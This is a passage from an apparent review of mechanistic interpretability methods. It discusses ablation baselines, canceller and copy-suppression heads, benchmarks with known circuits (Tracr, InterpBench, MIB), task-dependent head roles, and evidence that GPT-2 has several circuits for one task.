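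The effect of removing both groups was close to the sum of their separate effects, differing by at most 0.09. In the smallest model, on the first family of rules, the separate effects were −0.25 for the writers and +0.29 for the cancellers. These add up to roughly zero, so someone who had only removed both groups together would have concluded that they did nothing.

If the cancellers suppressed whatever the writers promoted, as in copy suppression, they would have little effect once the writers were removed, so removing both groups would hurt more than the sum of the two separate effects. Setting outputs to zero showed no consistent sign of this. When Han-yu Wang replaced the outputs with averages instead, removing both groups hurt more than the sum in five of the six cases, by up to 0.17. The estimates are too uncertain to establish whether the cancellers work this way, but the near-additivity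 is at least partly a result of using zero.

Head 4 in layer 11 of the smallest model was one of the strongest cancellers, and nearly all of its negative contribution came from the labels in the examples. To test whether the prompt's content mattered, Han-yu Wang kept the head's attention fixed but shuffled the values it read from different positions. This removed 82% of the negative contribution under one family of rules and 52% under the other, so the head's effect depended on the prompt's content and was not just a fixed reduction applied to every answer.

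When the model had to give opposites of words, the same head helped slightly, since removing it made the correct answer less likely. On capital cities, removing it made almost no difference. As a group, the cancellers from the first family of rules helped much more with opposites. The label "canceller" fits these heads across the two families of rules, where the groups kept their opposing effects in every test, but it doesn't fit them on the opposites task. Han-yu Wang defines the role only relative to a model, a task and a way of measuring the answer.

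### What replaces the missing output

Ablation always replaces a component's output with something, even if only zeros. The measured effect is relative to that replacement, so a different replacement can suggest a different role.

Replacing a component's output with zero is simple but arbitrary. Suppose an attention head adds roughly the same vector to every sentence, with small variations that carry information. Later components may depend on the constant part. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, so any damage may come from losing the constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and instead replaced outputs with their averages, which removes only the variation.

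The average depends on which sentences go into it. In the sentences about Mary and John, one name always occurs twice. An average over them would still carry the information that a name is repeated, so replacing a duplicate token head's output with it might appear harmless. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

Patching from another run misses whatever the two inputs share. The result can also vary with the run chosen, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each intervention.

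The choice can reverse a conclusion. These are the accuracies that Han-yu Wang reports for the 1-billion-parameter model on the second family of rules, which asks whether the sum of two numbers is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7:

| Heads replaced | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Writers | 31.2% | 63.4% |
| Cancellers | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Both | 38.6% | 67.4% |

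Replacing the components labelled writers with zero lowered the model's accuracy, but replacing them with an average raised it. The log-probability measure fell in both cases, by 0.99 and 0.40 respectively, so it supported the label both times. Han-yu Wang notes that accuracy ignores the size of each change, so the two measures can disagree.

A simpler explanation for the large swings may be that the replacements pushed the model towards one label or the other, whatever the rule. If the study sampled the numbers and divisors evenly, the sum would be divisible only about 29% of the time. A model that always gave the label for "divisible" would then score about 29%, and one that always gave the other label about 71%. The scores of 31.2% and 67.4% are close to those figures. Reporting how often the model chose each label would show whether this happened.

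### When an intervention supports a general claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers must specify before a study's result can support a claim about a component. It starts from three kinds of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes: whether a component's activity goes along with a behaviour, whether changing the component changes the behaviour, and whether a change would have altered the output in one particular case. Answering an earlier question does not by itself answer a later one.

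A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The study rated each claim's strength partly by its verb, so a claim that used "encodes" counted as strong even if its writers meant something weaker. The figure is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of false results.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating. "Head A matters for the task" could refer to the head's direct effect (3.0 in the invented example) or its total effect (0.5). Researchers should also state which interventions the claim covers. A claim tested by replacing a component's output with zeros may not hold when the output is replaced with an average, as the writers show. A label that holds under several reasonable replacements deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single replacement.

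They also ask which other explanations fit the evidence, and call these an equivalence class. "Name mover" and "token copier" belong to the same class until someone tests the heads on words that aren't names. This is a more formal version of Mace's problem of too many candidate functions, and the remedy is again an experiment whose result depends on which candidate is correct.

Calling a component "the mechanism" behind a behaviour requires more than showing that it can produce the behaviour. If inserting a component's activation produces the behaviour, the component is sufficient in that setting, but the model may not need it, since another route might produce the same output. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by restoring a component in a damaged run and by damaging it in a normal one. Even if a component passes both tests, other components might pass them too.

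Joshi and colleagues also argue that necessity is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case, which interventions usually can't establish. This seems too strict for a single component. A researcher can rerun the model on the same sentence with the component removed, whereas an experiment on a mouse can't be repeated under identical conditions. Joshi and colleagues are right that the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed, but once that and the component's replacement are specified, the result for that sentence can be calculated. Claims about concepts are harder to test. For example, it is hard to establish whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, because it is unclear which change to the activations would count as recognising it.

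The last condition is that a claim should extend to new inputs and models only as far as the evidence supports. McDougall and colleagues can claim that copy suppression is the main role of the head they studied on ordinary web text, because they tested it there. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of them in the Pythia models, but they don't claim to understand the mechanism in either.

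## Tests on systems whose functions are known in advance

Researchers can test a labeling method on a system whose designer assigned a function to each part and built the part to perform it. They apply the method as if they knew nothing about the design, then compare the resulting labels with the functions the designer assigned. They cannot do this with GPT-2, because they have no correct labels for its parts to compare against.

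### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and virtually identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Others had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and written a program that simulates each one. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

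Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped one or two. They call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use.

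The causal evidence is sound, because the simulation is deterministic and *Donkey Kong* never starts without that transistor. But the label is mistaken. In the causal-role account, starting *Donkey Kong* is the capacity ψ of the whole system, while the transistor's own capacity φ might be to help carry a digit in an addition. The experiment shows that some φ contributes to ψ, but "Donkey Kong transistor" describes ψ as if it were φ. If a fourth game needed the same addition, removing the transistor would stop that game too, and the label would fail.

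Labels based on activity did no better. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present was directly involved in setting that brightness. A statistical analysis of all the transistors together did identify the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording thought even this did little to explain how the chip processes information.

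They partly blame the behaviours they chose, because starting a game uses many operations at once. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation.

### Whether a processor is a fair test

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain than on a processor. They accept that people should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other, since neurons are far more complex than transistors and evolution doesn't work like a design team. But most of the differences they list make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment.

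*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* puts more weight on the removal of transistors one at a time. In a brain, damage in one place can change activity in distant places, so even removing every part in turn may not reveal what each contributes. Removing parts in combination would help when other parts compensate for a missing one, as happens in GPT-2. But it would not by itself correct the label "Donkey Kong transistor", because an experimenter who tests only three games still can't see that the transistor does addition.

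The chip reads a game's instructions from memory, and its transistors would be the same if nobody had ever written *Donkey Kong*, so none of them could be devoted to that game. A trained language model stores what it learned about a subject in its weights, so it could have a component devoted to that subject. But networks also have general-purpose components. An induction head copies from both poems and computer code, and a researcher who tested it only on poems might call it a "refrain head". Removing it would make the model worse at refrains, so that test would not show that the label is too narrow.

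### Transformers compiled from programs

A closer test needs a transformer whose components have known functions. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that change each token's information separately into MLPs, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

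One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the same task as in the circuit that Khan and colleagues' agent investigated. The program first marks each token as "x" or not, and then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "x a c x", it gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

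In the compiled model, the first MLP computes the marks and the second attention layer computes the fractions. Each result has its own dimension of the residual stream. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing, and are there only because the architecture requires attention layers and MLPs to alternate. These two layers are useful for testing, since any method that assigns them a function is wrong about them.

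Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero. Each variable also has its own space, so a researcher can read the variables directly from the activations, and a method could score well by relying on this separation. RASP can't express how language models raise and lower the probabilities of words. For reasons like these, Lindner and colleagues consider tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

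"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" tried to make its compiled models more realistic by using gradient descent to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training penalised the compressed model for wrong answers and for activations at any layer that differed from the original's. A model that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original had used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as the size of a single value.

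A researcher who used the compiler's labels to interpret the compressed model would therefore have been partly wrong, even though the labels came from the designers. A part may not work the way its designers intended, and in this case the difference didn't show in the model's answers.

### Training a network to have a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues train their models to get more realistic weights, but check that the intended circuit remains. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described for sentences about Mary and John.

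For each model based on a program, they match every working part of the compiled model to a part of a new network. If the compiled model has one attention head in a layer, they pick a head at random from the same layer of the new network and train it to do that job. These are unusual among trained heads in that somebody decided beforehand what each one was for. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

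$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + L_{\text{match}} + w\,L_{\text{strict}}$$

- $L_{\text{behaviour}}$ penalises wrong answers.
- $L_{\text{match}}$ comes from patching the same part in both models, with activations from the same second input, and penalises any difference between their outputs.
- $L_{\text{strict}}$ comes from patching a part of the new network that is outside the circuit, and penalises any change in the answer.

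An earlier version of this training used only the first two losses. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ using one of its three parts. Without the third loss, the other two parts can contribute to the output while the network passes every check on the intended part. In their experiments, parts outside the circuit affected the output when training omitted the third loss, and had little effect when training included it.

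Some parts outside the circuit did have an effect when Gupta and colleagues set their outputs to zero, although none did when they patched the parts or replaced their outputs with averages. The third loss allows a part to add the same amount on every input, and zeroing removes that amount too. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean their circuits "are not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

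They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models. Each method ranks the connections between components by importance. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, did best overall. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, did poorly. A version of it that uses integrated gradients, which combine estimates from several points between the two inputs, did about as well as ACDC.

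Earlier tests, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not clearly separated ACDC from one of the methods it beat here. Testing on known circuits can therefore settle comparisons that those tests left unclear. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they trained the models until they passed every check. If so, some gradient methods may have scored lower because of how the benchmark was built.

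### Scores with and without an answer key

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, wanted a benchmark that also covers ordinary language models. *MIB* stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits, and includes a single model with a known circuit, which they trained in the style of InterpBench to complete the sentences about Mary and John. The other models are ordinary ones, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They have no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues score how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

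$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of two answers, measured for the circuit $C$ alone, for the full network $N$, and with every component ablated ($\varnothing$). A circuit that matches the full network has $f = 1$. They calculate $f$ for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so lower is better. For GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, the table compares this distance with AUROC on the known circuit.

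| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, averages as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

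Patching each connection gave the best result on GPT-2 but the worst on the known circuit, where it ranked connections worse than guessing would. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections separately can miss their combined effects. The second explanation can't account for the poor result on its own, since attribution patching also treats connections separately and scored 0.73.

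The two columns show that a method can do very well by one standard and badly by the other. They come from different models, however, so they don't prove that reproducing a model's behaviour is a poor guide to its circuit. The AUROC scores are also rough, since three random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5. The scores in the other column depend on what replaces the components outside the circuit, and according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing this can even reverse the ranking of methods.

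The second track is closer to role labels. Researchers propose a procedure that the model might follow and look for features that correspond to one step in it. For example, a model might add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. If certain features represent the carry, patching them from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25, which has one, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such interventions in which the model's answer matches the procedure's.

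For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues found good evidence of features that represent the position of the right answer. The best method scored 93% at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B. For carrying in arithmetic, the best score in Gemma was only 44%, which they considered chance level, and the best in Llama was 65%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain dimensions of the activations.

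The low scores for carrying may mean that the methods missed the features, or that the models don't add by carrying at all. In a model compiled to carry, only the first explanation would be possible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entrants improved considerably on this track, partly by using non-linear methods to find features. More flexible methods can also fit a variable that the model doesn't use, so it would help to run them on compiled models that add without carrying.

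### From known circuits to ordinary models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, object that benchmarks like these assume one correct circuit for each task, and they report that GPT-2 has several. The assumption is reasonable for InterpBench, because $L_{\text{strict}}$ penalises any second route to the answer. But InterpBench therefore doesn't test how a method handles a task with several circuits, and a method that always reports a single circuit could get full marks.

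Finding a circuit also doesn't establish what its parts do. AUROC measures only whether a method ranks the right connections highly. A method could get a perfect score on the microprocessor by finding every transistor that *Donkey Kong* needs, without identifying what each one does. Khan and colleagues did test role labels against known answers, and three of their four agents clearly beat simple guessing.

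Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in their small models won't give faithful results on the largest models either. This is plausible for many methods, but a method might fail because of an oddity in the benchmark, such as the small gradients they noticed, and still work on ordinary networks. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that some methods may rely on properties that only real models have.

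Success on these tests is evidence that a method works, but it supports a label on an ordinary model only to the extent that the model resembles those tested. Each InterpBench model does one small task, whereas a language model reuses its components across a great many tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on the Mary and John task, no single combination of method and measure recovered the whole circuit that researchers had previously described. That circuit also came from an analysis, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the earlier description or the new results are incomplete.

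Researchers could also use known systems to check the tests they apply to labels. They could take a model whose components have known roles, collect the labels that correctly predict its behaviour on new inputs and interventions, and count how many of those labels are wrong. Testing the transistor labels on a fourth game would be a small version of this. If wrong labels often passed, researchers would need harder tests before trusting labels on a model whose components have unknown roles.

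## One component in several roles, and several circuits for one task

A language model reuses its components, so a label chosen on one task may not fit another. For example, Han-yu Wang found a head that worked against the right answer under two families of rules. The same head helped slightly when the model had to give opposites.

A label such as "the planner" can also be wrong because "the" implies that there is only one. If several components or circuits can do the same job, it may be accurate to call each of them "a planner" instead.

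### The same heads under two instructions

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) changed a model's task but kept the facts in the prompt the same. Each prompt lists three points, A, B and C, and specifies whether each of three arrows is present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. In one task, the question is whether the first two arrows are both present, forming a path from A to C through B. In the other, the question is whether the direct arrow from A to C is present. If the path exists but the direct arrow doesn't, the correct answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

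The researchers studied five open models: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. In each model they followed three attention heads at increasing depth (H1, H2 and H3) and one later point in the residual stream.

They distinguish a component's importance from its influence. Importance is a form of ablation. It measures how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one falls when an average replaces the component's output. Influence measures what a small push to one component does to a later one:

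$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the states of the later site $j$ after the researchers push head $i$ up or down by $\delta = 2$ units along a direction that separates the two instructions. One unit is a standard deviation of the normal activity along that direction. The rest of the model runs as usual, so the result includes effects that pass through other components.

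In the smaller Falcon model, H1's effects differed with the question. Switching from the path question to the direct question raised its influence on H3 from 0.0107 to 0.0238, lowered its influence on the later residual point from 0.0446 to 0.0346, and brought its influence on H2 from −0.0145 to almost zero. These effects are small, since pushing H1 by one unit moves H3 by at most about a fiftieth of a unit.

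Mohapatra and Bassett also report that influence changes more than importance. For four of the models, they treated the six influence values as one vector and the four importance values as another, and measured how far each turned when the question changed. The influence vector turned further in all four. But the later residual point made up at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length, so changes in the heads' values could hardly turn that vector. The table also gives their results for the heads alone.

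| Model | How much further influence turned, all sites | Influence, heads only | Importance, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3 14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

When only heads were included, their importance to the answer changed more across instructions than their effects on one another in two of the four models, and none of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. So there is good evidence that heads affect one another differently under different instructions, but not that these effects change more than the heads' importance does.

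### Switching the task inside the model

In a second experiment on Gemma and Qwen, Mohapatra and Bassett numbered the three facts in the prompt and asked either whether Fact 1 was present or whether Fact 2 was. They averaged the difference between the model's activations under the two questions, and added this vector to the residual stream before layer 12 while the written question was still about Fact 1. They calculated the vector from prompts for which both questions had the same answer, so that it would reflect which fact the question was about and not the answer.

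Both models then answered as if the prompt had asked about the other fact. They switched to the other answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers, and stayed correct on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The heads switched too. Before the edit, changing Fact 1 altered H3's output in Gemma by an average squared distance of 16.4, while changing Fact 2 altered it by only 0.2. After the edit, the figures were 0.1 for Fact 1 and 16.7 for Fact 2. A researcher who had studied H3 using only the first question might have called it the "Fact 1 head", a label that would have been wrong after the edit.

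However, the edit changed H3's input and left its weights alone, so the head applied the same rule before and after. The label "carries the fact that the question asks about" would fit both conditions, and would have let a researcher predict the switch. Whether H3 has one role or two therefore depends partly on how general a label the researcher chooses.

The general label fits far too many heads. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head in both models from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the head's response moved entirely from the original fact to the other one. In the last nine layers, the median was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. H3 is therefore one of many heads that fit the label "carries the requested fact". Restoring H2 or H3 to its pre-edit output undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer.

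They also tested whether knowing the task helps to predict what a head will do, which is close to asking whether a label matches what a component does. For each prompt, they pushed H2 in two directions and recorded how H3 responded, which gave a matrix that predicts a change in H3 from a change in H2. They made one matrix before the edit and another after it. Then they gave H2 the output it would have had if one fact in the prompt were different, and compared the real change in H3 with predictions from the matrix for the current condition (before or after the edit) and from the average of both matrices.

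The matching map, made for the current condition, had 53.6% less prediction error than the averaged map in Gemma but only 5.0% less in Qwen, partly because neither map worked well in Qwen. Compared with predicting no change in H3, the matching map removed 82% of the error in Gemma and 19% in Qwen, and the averaged map removed 60% and 15%. The researchers also tested the maps on the same prompts they had used to make them, whereas a label has to hold on new prompts.

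In a final experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on tasks that involved deciding whether two particular arrows were both present, so each arrow mattered only if the other was there. They gave H2 the same push whether or not the arrow could affect the answer. When it could, H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. But after they subtracted the effects of random pushes, the difference in Gemma came from only one of the two arrows and was slightly reversed for the other.

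On the causal-role account, a component's function is relative to a capacity, so none of this is paradoxical. But a short label therefore leaves something out. If a head helped plan rhymes in verse and did something else in prose, the label "planner" would need the qualifier "when the model writes verse".

### Copying a word and learning from context

Some labels describe an operation, and others describe what the operation contributes to the whole model. For example, "copies the word that came next last time" describes an operation, while "produces in-context learning" describes a contribution to the model's ability to pick up patterns and tasks from its prompt. In Cummins's terms, the operation is the part's capacity φ, and the model's ability is the system's capacity ψ.

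Olsson and colleagues made a narrow and a broad claim about induction heads, and only the broad one, about their role in in-context learning, is seriously disputed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes a debate over how directly induction heads are involved in in-context learning, citing 2025 work by Yin and Steinhardt and by Feucht and colleagues. The main other candidates for this role are function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

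A prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then give "wide". The answer, "narrow", has not appeared yet, so a head that only copies earlier words can't supply it. A head that carries the task "give the opposite" could lead later components to apply it to "wide". Those who attribute this task to induction heads can reply that some of these heads match words by abstract similarity as well as by exact repetition. Such matching might help the model find the relevant examples, but another component would still have to produce "narrow".

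Researchers can compare induction heads and function-vector heads by ablating each group in turn and testing the model on tasks like this one. Some heads may qualify for both groups, so removing all the induction heads could also remove some function-vector heads. A fair comparison would therefore remove only heads that belong to only one group. Researchers would also need to specify whether "in-context learning" means predicting a long text better as it goes on or performing a new task after a few examples, because induction heads could matter a great deal for the first and little for the second.

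A head that copies correctly on repeated random tokens is an induction head, even if function-vector heads turn out to account for most of the performance on tasks with examples. In that case, though, "the mechanism of in-context learning" would be a bad name for it.

### Carrying a label over to another model

Researchers found many of these heads in one or two models and would like the labels to apply to others. Trott asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" component, and suggests five ways in which components might correspond:

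- function: they meet the same functional definition;
- development: they form at a similar point in training;
- position: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth;
- relations: they interact with other components in similar ways;
- configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

He tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each size trained nine times from different random starting points. He recorded the strongest previous-token attention in each model at 16 points in training.

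In models of every size, previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. They appeared slightly earlier and became stronger in larger models. Their positions were much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some training runs and layer 4 in others, and their positions varied even more between models of different sizes. The statement "the previous-token head is in layer 3" could therefore be true of only some models with the same design and training data.

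Trott measured only where the heads attend, and he acknowledges that this doesn't establish what they contribute to predictions. He thinks two components must match in function to count as doing the same thing, but that no other correspondence is strictly necessary.

He also considers induction heads promising candidates for labels that carry over, because they correspond in four of the five ways. One of the four is their relation to a previous-token head. The test on random tokens doesn't establish that relation, so researchers would have to check it in each model.

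### Two circuits with perfect scores

Chen and colleagues asked whether a model could have more than one circuit for the same task. Their main case was again GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. They divided the model into about 32,500 connections between components and looked for small sets of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. They call such a circuit a "sheaf".

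The search leaves the model's weights alone. It gives each connection $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, and a function σ turns this into a value between 0 and 1, which is roughly the chance of keeping the connection. An optimiser then adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises keeping many connections. The third penalises a circuit if the connections it leaves out can do the task on their own. Each λ sets the weight of its term.

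The last term pushes solutions apart. If $R$ is the set of connections in an earlier solution and $|E|$ is the total number of connections, then

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Only connections from $R$ add to this sum when they are kept, so the search will reuse an old connection only if it helps enough to outweigh the increase.

The method found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, each less than 4% of the total. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues say this is close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, so the overlap is about twice what chance would give, but still very small.

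Most pairs were probably less distinct than this one. Chen and colleagues also ran two series of twenty searches, one with the penalty and one that varied only the random starting values. The first two circuits overlapped by 12.9% in the series with the penalty and by 18.5% in the series without it. Still, only 11 connections appeared in all twenty circuits with the penalty and 20 without it, and average accuracy was above 99% in both series.

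On other tasks, such as choosing between "herself" and "himself", pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and their accuracies ranged from 91.3% to 100%. A smaller Pythia model showed the same pattern, although its circuits for the Mary and John task were only about 80% accurate.

The two circuits overlapped much more in components than in connections, sharing 64.2% of the components that appeared in either. Much of this overlap is unsurprising, because each circuit used around 70% of the model's components. But role labels usually belong to components, and two circuits could contain the same name mover and supply it with information in different ways. The result is therefore stronger evidence against calling either one "the circuit for this task" than against calling a component "the name mover".

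### Whether the intact model uses both

One objection is that the search may build a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. Because the search can switch off any of 32,500 connections, it might leave a working circuit made of parts that normally do something else.

Chen and colleagues ran the model without each circuit's connections, and its accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing. The remaining connections therefore can't do the task on their own. But the third term in the search objective favours circuits whose removal makes the model fail, so the drop is partly a result of the optimisation and not an independent check.

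This result is also hard to reconcile with two independent routes to the answer. The model without the first circuit still has 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, so it ought to do fairly well if the second circuit works on its own in normal use. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 shared connections, or perhaps the second works only when most of the model is switched off. The control doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

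Chen and colleagues also tried three other methods of finding circuits. ACDC doesn't optimise a mask, but its results changed when they altered the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. Of the 608 connections that appeared at least once, only 174 appeared every time. Edge attribution patching produced different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences, though its circuits performed fairly poorly. These results show that the variety doesn't come only from the penalty or from optimising a mask. But an unreliable method would also give varied results, even if the model had just one circuit.

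Results from the third method, Edge Pruning, suggest that the overlap between circuits depends heavily on the standard of success. The least similar pair overlapped by 34% when circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, but by 6.4% when they only had to prefer the right name to the wrong one. Chen and colleagues think the stricter standard makes the method keep connections that have nothing to do with the task. Alternatively, the looser standard may allow circuits that get the right name in ways the model doesn't.

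They also give a counting argument. The number of ways to choose 1,158 connections from 32,500 has more than 2,000 digits. A limited set of test sentences can distinguish only a limited number of results, so some very different sets of connections should have almost the same effect. But this shows only that two circuits match each other, and the theorem has to assume that they also match the full model. Counting alone also doesn't take training into account, so the same argument could apply to an untrained network that can't do the task.

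Running the search on a network with random weights would show how much the search can build by itself. Researchers could also test the two circuits inside the intact model. They would replace only the signals on one circuit's connections with those from a sentence with different names, then do the same for the other circuit. If each replacement changed the answer, the model probably uses both circuits normally. Chen and colleagues say the alternative circuits are present and active when the model runs normally, but a connection can be active without contributing to the answer.

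### A circuit of three connections

Chen and colleagues looked for an essential core among the few connections that their very different circuits shared. They found three connections that together did the task with 86.7% accuracy, without any others. These form a single route from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

This is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. This may explain how such a small circuit works. Nothing reaches the head's queries and keys, so it should attend equally to every word so far. "John" has appeared twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the full model, though, Wang and colleagues found that the same head reduces the right answer's lead. If this explanation is correct, the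 three connections solve the task by using the head in a way the intact model doesn't.

The three connections at first seemed essential. Removing them from the earlier circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit with more than 80%. Chen and colleagues then divided the sentences into two types, according to whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They found sparse and accurate circuits for each type that used none of the three connections. They conclude that the connections are indispensable only if the two types are treated as a single task.

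But dividing the sentences also makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in one type of sentence and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either type by using position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. Avoiding the three connections this way wouldn't show that they are unnecessary for the original task, which requires the model to handle both types.

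Removing any one of the connections in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below chance. This is puzzling because once the head's connection to the output is gone, its input from the first MLP can matter only through the few components that come later. Using zeros as replacements might partly explain the result, but it needs an independent check before anyone builds on it.

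### Counting every explanation in a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can examine every possible circuit, which avoids using a search that might favour some circuits over others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network that had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

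One study tested whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the chosen standard. The researchers switched off every possible combination of a network's parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or". On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit.

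They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They looked for neurons in the intact network that could represent the intermediate steps, and tested each match by patching, as Mueller and colleagues did for carrying in arithmetic. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

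The objection about building a new mechanism has less force here, because this second test leaves the rest of the network running. The main weakness is that XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few ways to tell rival explanations apart. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has to compute far more, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

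Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different procedures, or if they place the same procedure in different neurons. Explanations that differ only in the second way need not conflict, because two groups of neurons might both represent "at least one input is 1". A label saying that one group represents this step would then be true, unless it also claimed that no other group does.

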